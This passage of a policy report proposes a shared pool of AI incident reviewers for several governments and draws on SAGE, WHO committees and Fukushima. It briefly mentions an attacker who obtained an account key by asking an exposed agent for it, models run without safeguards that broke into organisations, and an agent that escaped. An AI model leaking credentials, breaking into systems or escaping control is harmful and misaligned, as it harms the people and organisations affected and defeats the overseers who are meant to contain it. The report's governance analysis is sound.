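A pool can reduce these drawbacks by separating trade secrets from safety lessons. METR currently puts internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, along with model architectures, training methods and release dates. That is understandable, but rivals need to hear about incidents far more than about architectures. Each team could keep the raw evidence to itself and record its safety findings on a standard form. Two or three people who did not work inside any of the developers could then compare the forms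 and look for shared weaknesses. They would sometimes miss connections visible only in the raw evidence, but the pool would keep much of the benefit of comparison.

### Attacks on a body that holds everyone's secrets

A body that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring and believes the attackers saw no sensitive information in either.

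In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an application written with AI. A flaw in the application silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use a lot of computing and the models' developer had provided the credit free, so there was no bill and no natural limit on spending.

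The barriers worked in this case, since the researcher had no access to sensitive data and the key gave access only to public models. But the attacker got in through a server that METR did not manage, a month after METR had published its confidentiality practice, including its controls on staff computers. Clients should therefore ask a pool what its rules are and how it checks that staff follow them.

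In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for searching its evaluation data. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it contained some private model data. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had briefly probed the same tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw.

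METR responded to the tip by shutting down nearly all its public services and cutting off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. This was sensible, but if a shared pool did the same, one attack could interrupt every client's reviews, possibly during an emergency. The pool should keep a separate system ready so that urgent reviews can continue.

Since then, METR has hired a security lead, moved its public services to a separate system and added alerts for unusual spending. Sharing helps here, because four small review bodies would need four security teams. A pool can also leave most raw data on the developers' computers and keep only its notes and conclusions. It then has less to protect but depends more on the developers to preserve the records.

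### Reporting to governments with different laws

After an incident, several governments may need advice from the same reviewers but have different powers and tolerance for risk. The reviewers can give them all one statement of the facts and uncertainties, then advise each separately on what to do. Without a shared statement, officials can't tell whether two governments disagree about the facts or only about the response. This can confuse the public, as it did after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

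The Canadian department's guidance is a good basis for the shared statement. The department asks evaluators to explain the purpose of their work, their methods, the exact version and settings of the model, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The settings matter a lot in incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the Claude models that broke into three organisations were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. A government that didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the public versions were equally dangerous.

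The guidance also calls for confidence intervals. In its example, a model succeeds at 83 of 100 tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Suppose these were hacking tasks, and one country restricts any model that would succeed at more than 70% of them, while another sets the limit at 80%. If both governments read this result correctly, the first can be fairly sure that the model is over its limit, but the second can't be and may want more tests.

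Governments can also reasonably make different decisions because they have different things to lose. Suppose reviewers estimate a 10% chance that an agent will escape again within a month and do €100 million of damage in each of two countries. The expected damage is €10 million in each. Suppose also that suspending the model would cost one country €5 million and the other €20 million, because the second country's hospitals rely on it. On these figures, only the first should suspend it. Reviewers can supply the probability and help estimate the damage, but each government has to decide how much risk to accept.

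If the reviewers disagree, the shared statement should record who disagrees, why, and what evidence would settle the matter. When the European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines can't reach consensus, its opinion also includes the minority's position and reasons. A government that disagrees could attach a comment, but should not be able to rewrite the statement or delay it for the others.

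The guidance was written mainly for planned tests and doesn't cover the order in which to notify people in an emergency. It does distinguish between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may each need a different level of detail. The table adds rival developers and gives suggested times for notifying each group.

| Recipient | What the reviewers send | When |
|---|---|---|
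| Developer under review | Full findings, including how to reproduce the fault | As soon as reviewers confirm them |
| Rival developers | Enough detail to find the same fault, without the first developer's name | Within 72 hours, under the duty to warn |
| All government clients | The shared statement, with sensitive evidence for officials who have the necessary clearance | At the same hour |
| Each government client | Advice on its own laws and options | With the shared statement, or within a day |
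| Public | The shared statement, without attack methods, private test questions or trade secrets | 24 hours after governments |

All governments should get the statement at the same hour, because one that got it early could tell its own companies first or present its version of events before the others knew the facts. But if an agent is threatening a particular country's systems, the pool should warn that government immediately and tell the others that it has done so.

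Officials have 24 hours before publication to prepare, but in that time people could also leak the news or trade on it. Several frontier developers or their parent companies are publicly traded, so the hour of publication matters too. At 21:00 UTC, the main stock markets in London and New York have closed and Tokyo's has not yet opened. If the statement leaks earlier, the pool should publish it immediately.

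## How emergency scientific advisers fared under the same pressures

Governments have long shared scientific advisers in emergencies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one British group advised four governments. The WHO sets up small committees whose advice goes to all its member states. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, by contrast, each government relied mainly on its own advisers, who often had different data.

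### One advisory group for four governments

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no permanent members. When a crisis begins, the UK government's chief scientific adviser invites suitable experts, chairs their meetings and takes their conclusions to ministers. The fullest account of its work in the pandemic is *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* by Baroness Hallett (2025), who chairs the UK's public inquiry. She counts 105 meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, or about one a week. More than 350 scientists contributed. Nobody had designed SAGE for an emergency this long, since most earlier ones had been short.

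Hallett thinks SAGE gave high-quality advice and needs no fundamental change. Most of the weaknesses she found concern who took part, what ministers asked and how much the public could see.

Sir Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, and Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, worked with SAGE's officials to draw up the first list of experts. They looked for people who had worked on earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance later accepted that officials tended to appoint scientists they already knew. Most of the advisers were unpaid, and many kept their university jobs. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the group on behavioural science, told the inquiry that at the start nobody had time for a systematic search. Only people who could take a lot of time away from work and home could contribute much.

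A few institutions therefore had a lot of influence. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the modelling group. He thought a broader group would have given more robust advice. The modellers did compare work from several universities, which gave some protection against one team's mistake, but models that use the same poor data can all be wrong together.

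The BBC reports that key UK advisers later admitted underestimating how fast Covid was spreading. According to Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, inquiry chair Baroness Hallett found that containment had failed by March 12, 2020, but that the advisers did not recommend abandoning it because they did not know how far the virus had spread. More modellers might have questioned the assumptions sooner, though more testing would probably have helped more. The Hugging Face investigators similarly lacked information because their transcripts were incomplete.

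Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, object that Hallett did not ask why the advisers had accepted faulty assumptions. The question is fair, although Heneghan is not a neutral critic, since he had advised Prime Minister Boris Johnson as a dissenting scientist.

#### Questions that clients asked, and one they did not

Government departments set many of SAGE's questions. Some were too detailed for the available evidence, while others were so vague that scientists had to clarify them before starting. Departments also sent requests directly to SAGE's sub-groups. Catherine Noakes, who chaired one of them, recalled Cabinet Office requests with "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought a central desk, where senior scientists and officials sorted requests, would have helped from the beginning. In the summer of 2020, officials set up a better system for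 sorting and tracking requests.

The modellers also neglected an important question without anyone telling them to. John Edmunds, a member of the group, said it was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because he was not sure politicians would accept such radical measures. AI reviewers could similarly fail to work out what shutting down a developer's main model would achieve if they assume a government would never order it.

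Scotland's own advisory group had a partial remedy, because it could raise subjects the Scottish government had not asked about. It did so eight times, on topics from testing to how to communicate risk. A reviewer pool could set aside a few reviewer-days in each emergency for questions no client has asked.

#### Unequal access to the same advice

SAGE was supposed to serve all four UK governments, but they did not all have access from the start. A Scottish public health official attended the first meeting, on January 22, 2020. Northern Ireland was not invited. Wales's invitation went to its chief scientific adviser, who did not attend because health was outside his responsibilities. Rob Orford, the Welsh adviser who covered health, first attended as an observer on February 11 and became a full participant on March 5.

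Northern Ireland also relied heavily on one person. Ian Young, the scientific adviser to its health department, was on sick leave from February 12 to March 23. Northern Ireland had no group of its own to interpret SAGE's work until he created one on April 27, more than three months after SAGE's first meeting. A pool of reviewers could have the same problem if only one official in a client government knows how to use a review, so each client should name a deputy for that official.

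Scotland's first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, complained that SAGE's advice did not fit Scottish conditions closely enough and that her ministers could not question its scientists directly. In response, she set up a Scottish group, which exchanged papers with SAGE. Wales and Northern Ireland also formed groups, and all three countries eventually had models based on local data. Wales had at first taken about 5% of the UK figures.

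These groups made the advice more useful locally, but they also took up senior officials' time. Scotland's chief medical officer attended only eight of the Scottish group's 40 meetings in 2020. The groups also didn't prevent their governments from making the most serious early mistake, which was acting too slowly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes the four governments' response as often "too little, too late", and criticises the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments for relying too much on the UK government to lead. A second advisory group is a weak check on the first if it starts late and works mainly from the first group's papers.

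#### Agreement and dissent

SAGE's minutes gave ministers one agreed view. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching agreement delayed advice by at most two days. Hallett thought agreement was worth the delay, but the delay still mattered. Infections were probably doubling every three days in Britain in mid-March 2020, and at that rate they grow by almost 60% in two days. An AI reviewer pool that promises a first note within 72 hours could not use two of its three days agreeing on wording. One reviewer should write the note, and colleagues who disagree can add a few lines of their own.

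The minutes only sometimes stated how confident the scientists were, and they left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, worried that a single view would push ministers towards a single policy. Jonathan Van-Tam, then England's deputy chief medical officer, thought giving ministers several opinions would be worse, because they would ask which adviser to believe and then rely on one person instead of a group.

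Hallett largely agrees with Van-Tam, but wants future minutes to give levels of confidence, explain the main uncertainties and offer a range of options. This seems a sensible compromise, because it would let a minister see that experts disagreed without having to settle the scientific argument.

#### Secrecy and the rival group

Ministers claimed to be "following the science", or words to that effect, at 15 of the 30 press conferences between March 17 and April 17, 2020. Officials customarily did not publish SAGE's minutes until an emergency was over, so the public could not check what most of that science was. Hallett also objects that the phrase made scientists seem responsible for ministers' decisions.

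In April 2020 the *Guardian* reported that Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had attended SAGE. Critics feared he had influenced the scientists, while the government said he had only listened and occasionally asked questions or offered help. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the minutes were secret. Hallett records Cummings attending four meetings in March and April. She thinks officials should be able to observe, because they can tell ministers how strong the evidence is, but ministers should still rely on the written advice.

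Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, founded a rival group called Independent SAGE that spring. Susan Michie, a psychologist who belonged to both groups, said the main reason was SAGE's secrecy. Unlike SAGE, the new group met in public and recommended policies. It gave the public a second opinion, though its name probably confused some people about which group was advising the government. It is hard to tell whether Independent SAGE corrected any of SAGE's errors, because the two groups often disagreed about policy as well as evidence.

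Johnson also sought second opinions in private. On September 20, 2020, he met a group that included Heneghan and other dissenting scientists. The next day SAGE advised the government to consider a short lockdown. Johnson chose milder measures, then announced a lockdown at the end of October. The dissenters may not have changed his mind, but he still had to judge which advice was better, as any client with two opinions must.

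SAGE released its first papers on March 20. On May 4 it named the participants who had agreed to be identified, and on May 29 it released all its minutes. After that it normally published within two weeks of each meeting. Vallance, who had started the process, thought publication should have begun with the first meeting. Whitty agreed that advice should normally be public, but he was more worried about naming participants, because many of the scientists had suffered abuse and others might refuse to serve.

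#### What the government changed

The UK Government (2026) broadly accepted Hallett's 19 recommendations in March 2026, but some of its promises are weaker than she asked for.

It will invite the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to observe SAGE from the start of any emergency, along with their chief medical officers if public health is affected. In 2020 this would have brought in Wales's chief medical officer but not Orford, who was neither chief medical officer nor chief scientific adviser. The new rules would have let him attend only as someone's deputy or as an additional official.

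Hallett also wanted a register of willing experts, with regular open calls for applications. The government already has a register and plans to improve its selection process in 2026. It describes open calls as a longer-term ambition, partly because officials would have to assess all the applicants. It has promised guidance by 2027 on when to compensate universities and companies whose staff spend a long time on SAGE.

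The government promises to release SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but it reserves the right to weigh several factors first, including public opinion. A future government could use this to delay publishing advice that would make its policy unpopular. Clients of a reviewer pool should therefore agree on a publication date and a short list of exceptions, which should not include public opinion.

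#### How far SAGE resembles a reviewer pool

A pool of AI safety reviewers would share many of SAGE's difficulties. Its members would have other jobs, its organisers would tend to call people they knew, and anxious officials would send it more questions than it could answer. But a register of experts would help the pool less than it would help SAGE, because there are far fewer AI safety specialists to list.

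The bigger difference is that nobody owned the virus. Scientists who criticised the government could go on studying it, and laboratories around the world could check their work. They depended on public bodies for some data, but no company could end their research by withdrawing access. An AI reviewer may worry that the developer under review could do that. Publishing minutes would show what the reviewers concluded, but probably not which questions they avoided to stay on good terms with the developer. The pool should therefore also publish the terms of access and any requests for evidence that the developer refused.

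### WHO's committees and the cost of hidden interests

When an outbreak may threaten several countries, WHO's director-general chooses a committee from a roster of experts. At least one member should be someone nominated by a country where the outbreak is happening. The committee advises on whether to declare an international emergency and how countries should respond, and the director-general decides.

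The committee for the 2009 influenza pandemic had a lighter job than SAGE. It met nine times in about 16 months and did not have to model each country's options. But its advice reached every member state, so doubts about a few experts could weaken confidence worldwide.

WHO made public only the name of the committee's chair, John MacKenzie. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010), MacKenzie says that the secrecy was partly meant to prevent conflicts of interest and that nobody from the drug industry had approached him. The secrecy makes some sense, since companies can't easily lobby people they can't identify.

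Secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking who was giving advice that affected a lot of money. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO declared a pandemic. When the virus turned out to be mild for most people, critics suggested that WHO had exaggerated the danger to help vaccine makers. The dispute grew in June 2010, after the *British Medical Journal* raised questions about the experts' possible links to industry (Healio, 2010). WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had affected the committee's decisions.

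WHO released the names and declared interests of its H1N1 committee on August 10, 2010, the day it announced that the pandemic was over (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO Declares Flu Pandemic Over*, 2010). It had always planned to wait until then. According to Sukkar's *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (2010), five of the 16 members and advisers had present or past ties to drug companies.

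WHO's H1N1 advisers had widely varying ties to drug companies. WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* lists Maria Zambon, whose public laboratory did contract work for vaccine manufacturers. It also lists Neil Ferguson, an adviser to the committee, who had consulted for three drug companies until 2007 and earned less than $7,000 from this work that year. A summary by KFF, an American health policy organisation, mentions another member who had been a paid consultant for five vaccine makers. WHO judged that none of these interests required it to exclude anyone. The members knew about each other's interests from the start and could take them into account, but the public did not learn of them for more than a year.

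WHO asked an outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, the head of the US Institute of Medicine, to review its response to the H1N1 pandemic. Cheng (2011), in *WHO's response to swine flu pandemic flawed*, reports that the draft review criticised the secret membership of WHO's emergency committee and called WHO's definition and phases of a pandemic "needlessly complex". Saez (2011), in *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic*, reports that the draft also cleared WHO of wrongdoing. The ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, notes that WHO's member states adopted the final review in May 2011.

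The advice may therefore have been honest, but WHO still spent more than a year defending it. A reviewer pool would risk the same problem if, for example, a government restricted a developer's model and the public learned a year later that one of the reviewers had consulted for a rival developer. Even if the review was right, the developer would have a good reason to demand another one. The pool should publish reviewers' names and interests when a review starts, unless someone's safety is at risk.

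WHO changed its practice after the review. In 2013 it named the members of its next emergency committee, on Middle East respiratory syndrome, while the committee was still at work. Amendments to the international health rules that took effect in September 2025 also require the director-general to tell member states who is on each committee. Later committees have faced plenty of criticism, mostly over their judgement. This is modest evidence that disclosure helps, but it can't show whether companies have less influence now, or whether they can more easily lobby members whose names they know.

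#### The divided committee of 2022

During the 2022 mpox outbreak, the WHO's emergency committee was divided over whether to declare an emergency. In June it advised against a declaration, though some members disagreed. When it met again on July 21, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Two days later the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway. He was the first director-general to do so without an emergency committee's backing.

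WHO published both sides' reasons. Those against a declaration pointed out that most cases were among men who had sex with men, that few patients were seriously ill and that a declaration might increase stigma. Those in favour pointed to rising case numbers and spread to new countries, and thought there was still a chance to stop the disease from establishing itself.

Global cases peaked the following month and then fell. Vaccination, immunity and changes in behaviour all affected the outbreak, and the declaration may have encouraged some of them, so the fall in cases does not show which side was right. But the procedure worked well. Tedros knew how closely the experts had divided, he had clear authority to decide, and outsiders could read the arguments. If the committee had followed SAGE's 2020 practice, readers of the minutes might have learned only that it opposed a declaration.

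Hallett heard that Britain's modellers, clinicians and behavioural scientists worked too separately during the 2022 mpox response, as they had in the Covid-19 pandemic two years earlier. This suggests that experience of one emergency is not enough, and that members of an advisory body also need to practise working together between emergencies.

In WHO's system, the country with the outbreak has some of the same interests as an AI developer after an incident. The country holds much of the early evidence and may lose trade or tourists if the advice is severe. It can also nominate a committee member. A developer should be able to explain its evidence to reviewers but should not choose any of them.

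The comparison with AI incidents is weaker once a disease has spread, because other countries then have their own patients and samples and can use them to check the first country's account. Outsiders often have no similar way to check an AI developer's account. WHO's member states also have a treaty duty to report serious outbreaks, while AI developers have no equivalent duty to a global body.

### Separate advisers after Fukushima

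On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors later melted. That evening, the government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave. By the next evening it had extended the zone to 10 and then 20 kilometres, and on March 15 it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors.

On March 16, 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised Americans within 50 miles (about 80 kilometres) of the Fukushima Daiichi plant to leave. That zone covered 16 times the area of Japan's 20-kilometre evacuation zone. Roughly 2 million people lived in it, compared with about 80,000 in Japan's.

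#### Why the distances differed

Each government had its own advisers, all of whom were short of facts. Many of the plant's instruments had failed, and most information came from its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). TEPCO, a safety agency and a commission of experts advised Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan. The commission's chair, Haruki Madarame, told Kan on March 12 that there would be no hydrogen explosion, but a reactor building exploded that afternoon. American officials worked from Washington and sent a team of 11 to Tokyo.

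The American commission lacked reliable data from the plant, so it ran computer simulations, including one of a large release from an imaginary site with four damaged reactors. Its officials also believed that a pool of used fuel at the plant had lost its water, which could have released a great deal of radiation. The commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that the pool had no water on the same day as the 50-mile advice. Japanese officials disputed this, and later checks showed that the pool still held water.

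The American advice therefore rested partly on a mistake. It may still have been a reasonable precaution, because the United States was advising fairly few of its citizens, most of whom could leave by car or plane. Japan would have had to move 2 million people, including hospital patients, during a natural disaster. More than 50 patients died during or soon after hurried evacuations of hospitals and care homes near the plant. Two governments with the same information could have chosen different distances.

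People living 60 kilometres from the plant heard only that the American government thought the area unsafe and their own government thought it safe. Nobody gave them a joint account of where the two governments disagreed about the facts and where their positions differed because of each government's circumstances.

Britain's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident shows that a government can separate its scientific assessment from its travel advice. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met during the accident. On March 15, Sir John Beddington, then the chief scientific adviser, told British residents through the embassy in Tokyo that, even in a reasonable worst case, the serious danger would stay within about 30 kilometres of the plant. The Foreign Office soon advised Britons in Tokyo to consider leaving anyway, but it cited possible problems with supplies, transport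 and communications as well as the plant, so readers could see that Britain had not changed its view of the radiation.

#### What separate advice caught

American aircraft measured radiation on the ground between March 17 and 19. The resulting map showed that the worst contamination stretched north-west from the plant rather than forming a circle around it. It extended well beyond 20 kilometres and reached the village of Iitate, most of which lies more than 30 kilometres away.

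Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, that could predict where radiation would travel. Officials did not use it to plan the evacuations, because they did not know how much the plant was releasing. Some people who left the 20-kilometre zone went north-west, into the contaminated area. American officials gave Japan their radiation measurements within days and published a map on March 22, but the Japanese government did not tell Iitate's residents to prepare to leave until April.

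American aircraft exposed an error in Japan's evacuation zone by finding contamination outside it. These measurements were useful because they were new evidence that did not depend on TEPCO. But a mistaken American belief about the fuel pool made the danger look greater than it was. The American 50-mile advice also confused people, because it was a separate public instruction and they could not tell what evidence it was based on.

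This is a reason for AI clients to pay for two sets of measurements in the most serious incidents but keep to one shared statement of the facts. It is only one accident, and a single international team with its own aircraft might have done as well as two national ones. But a single team that relied on TEPCO would probably have taken longer to find the contamination around Iitate. The delay in April also shows that someone must have a duty to answer a second team's findings quickly. In a reviewer pool, the lead reviewer could have 24 hours to accept a conflicting result or explain in writing why it is wrong.

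#### What changed afterwards

Japan's nuclear safety agency had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and in 2012 the government replaced it with a more independent regulator. During the Fukushima accident, the IAEA had mostly passed on information that Japan had confirmed, so in 2011 its member states asked it to analyse how a future accident might develop.

European regulators agreed in 2014 on a way to avoid conflicting advice in the first hours of a nuclear accident. Neighbouring countries would start by following the protective measures of the country where the accident happened, as long as those measures seemed reasonable. The countries would then change the measures together as they learned more. Governments have rehearsed this, but no accident on the scale of Fukushima has tested it.

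AI clients could copy the European rule with one change. They could all start with the pool's first safety advice, such as disconnecting a certain kind of agent from the internet, and jointly explain any later differences. They should not start with the developer's advice, since a developer has more to lose from a shutdown than from a delay.

Of the three cases, Fukushima is the closest to an AI incident in who controlled the evidence. TEPCO owned the site, employed the people who understood it and had reasons to play down the damage. But anyone with an aircraft and a detector can measure radiation that spreads beyond a plant, whereas an AI agent's transcripts stay with the developer. Victims' records are the nearest substitute, but they can show only what the agent did outside the developer's network, not why.

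Nuclear advisers also had agreed limits on radiation dose, above which people should leave. AI reviewers have no comparable limits, so two governments could accept the same findings but lack a common scale for judging the danger.

### Failures, safeguards and the evidence for them

Several of the safeguards are recent, and governments have tested few of them in a large emergency. The table includes the ones a reviewer pool could most easily adopt.

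| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's organisers chose many experts they already knew | A register, with open calls for applications | None yet; the UK has a register, but open calls are only a long-term aim |
| Unpaid advisers could help only if they had time to spare | Payment to their employers | None yet; UK guidance is due by 2027 |
| Departments sent SAGE vague, urgent and overlapping requests | One desk that sorts and tracks requests | Moderate; Hallett found that the process improved from the summer of 2020, but gives no waiting times |
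| Modellers neglected lockdowns because they doubted politicians would accept them | Time reserved for questions that no client has asked | Weak; Scotland's group raised subjects itself eight times, with unknown effect |
| Wales and Northern Ireland joined SAGE late, and one adviser's illness left a gap | Invitations from the first day, and a named deputy | None yet; the UK has changed its invitations, but not faced another pandemic |
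| SAGE's minutes left out minority views | A published record of how experts divided, with both sides' reasons | Moderate; in 2022 WHO's director-general could weigh a nine-to-six split and explain his decision |
| The public could not read SAGE's advice | Publication within two weeks, with protection for advisers | Moderate; SAGE kept working after it began to publish, but nobody has isolated the effect on trust |
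| WHO hid its advisers' names and industry ties | Names and interests published at the start | Moderate; later disputes were mostly about judgement, but companies' influence is hard to measure |
| Japan's evacuation zone missed contamination to the north-west | A second team with its own measurements, and a deadline for answering them | Strong for the measurements, which found the error within days; none for the deadline, which Japan did not have |
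| Governments gave different distances without a joint explanation | One statement of the facts, and the same first advice from every government | Weak; European governments have practised a similar rule only in exercises |
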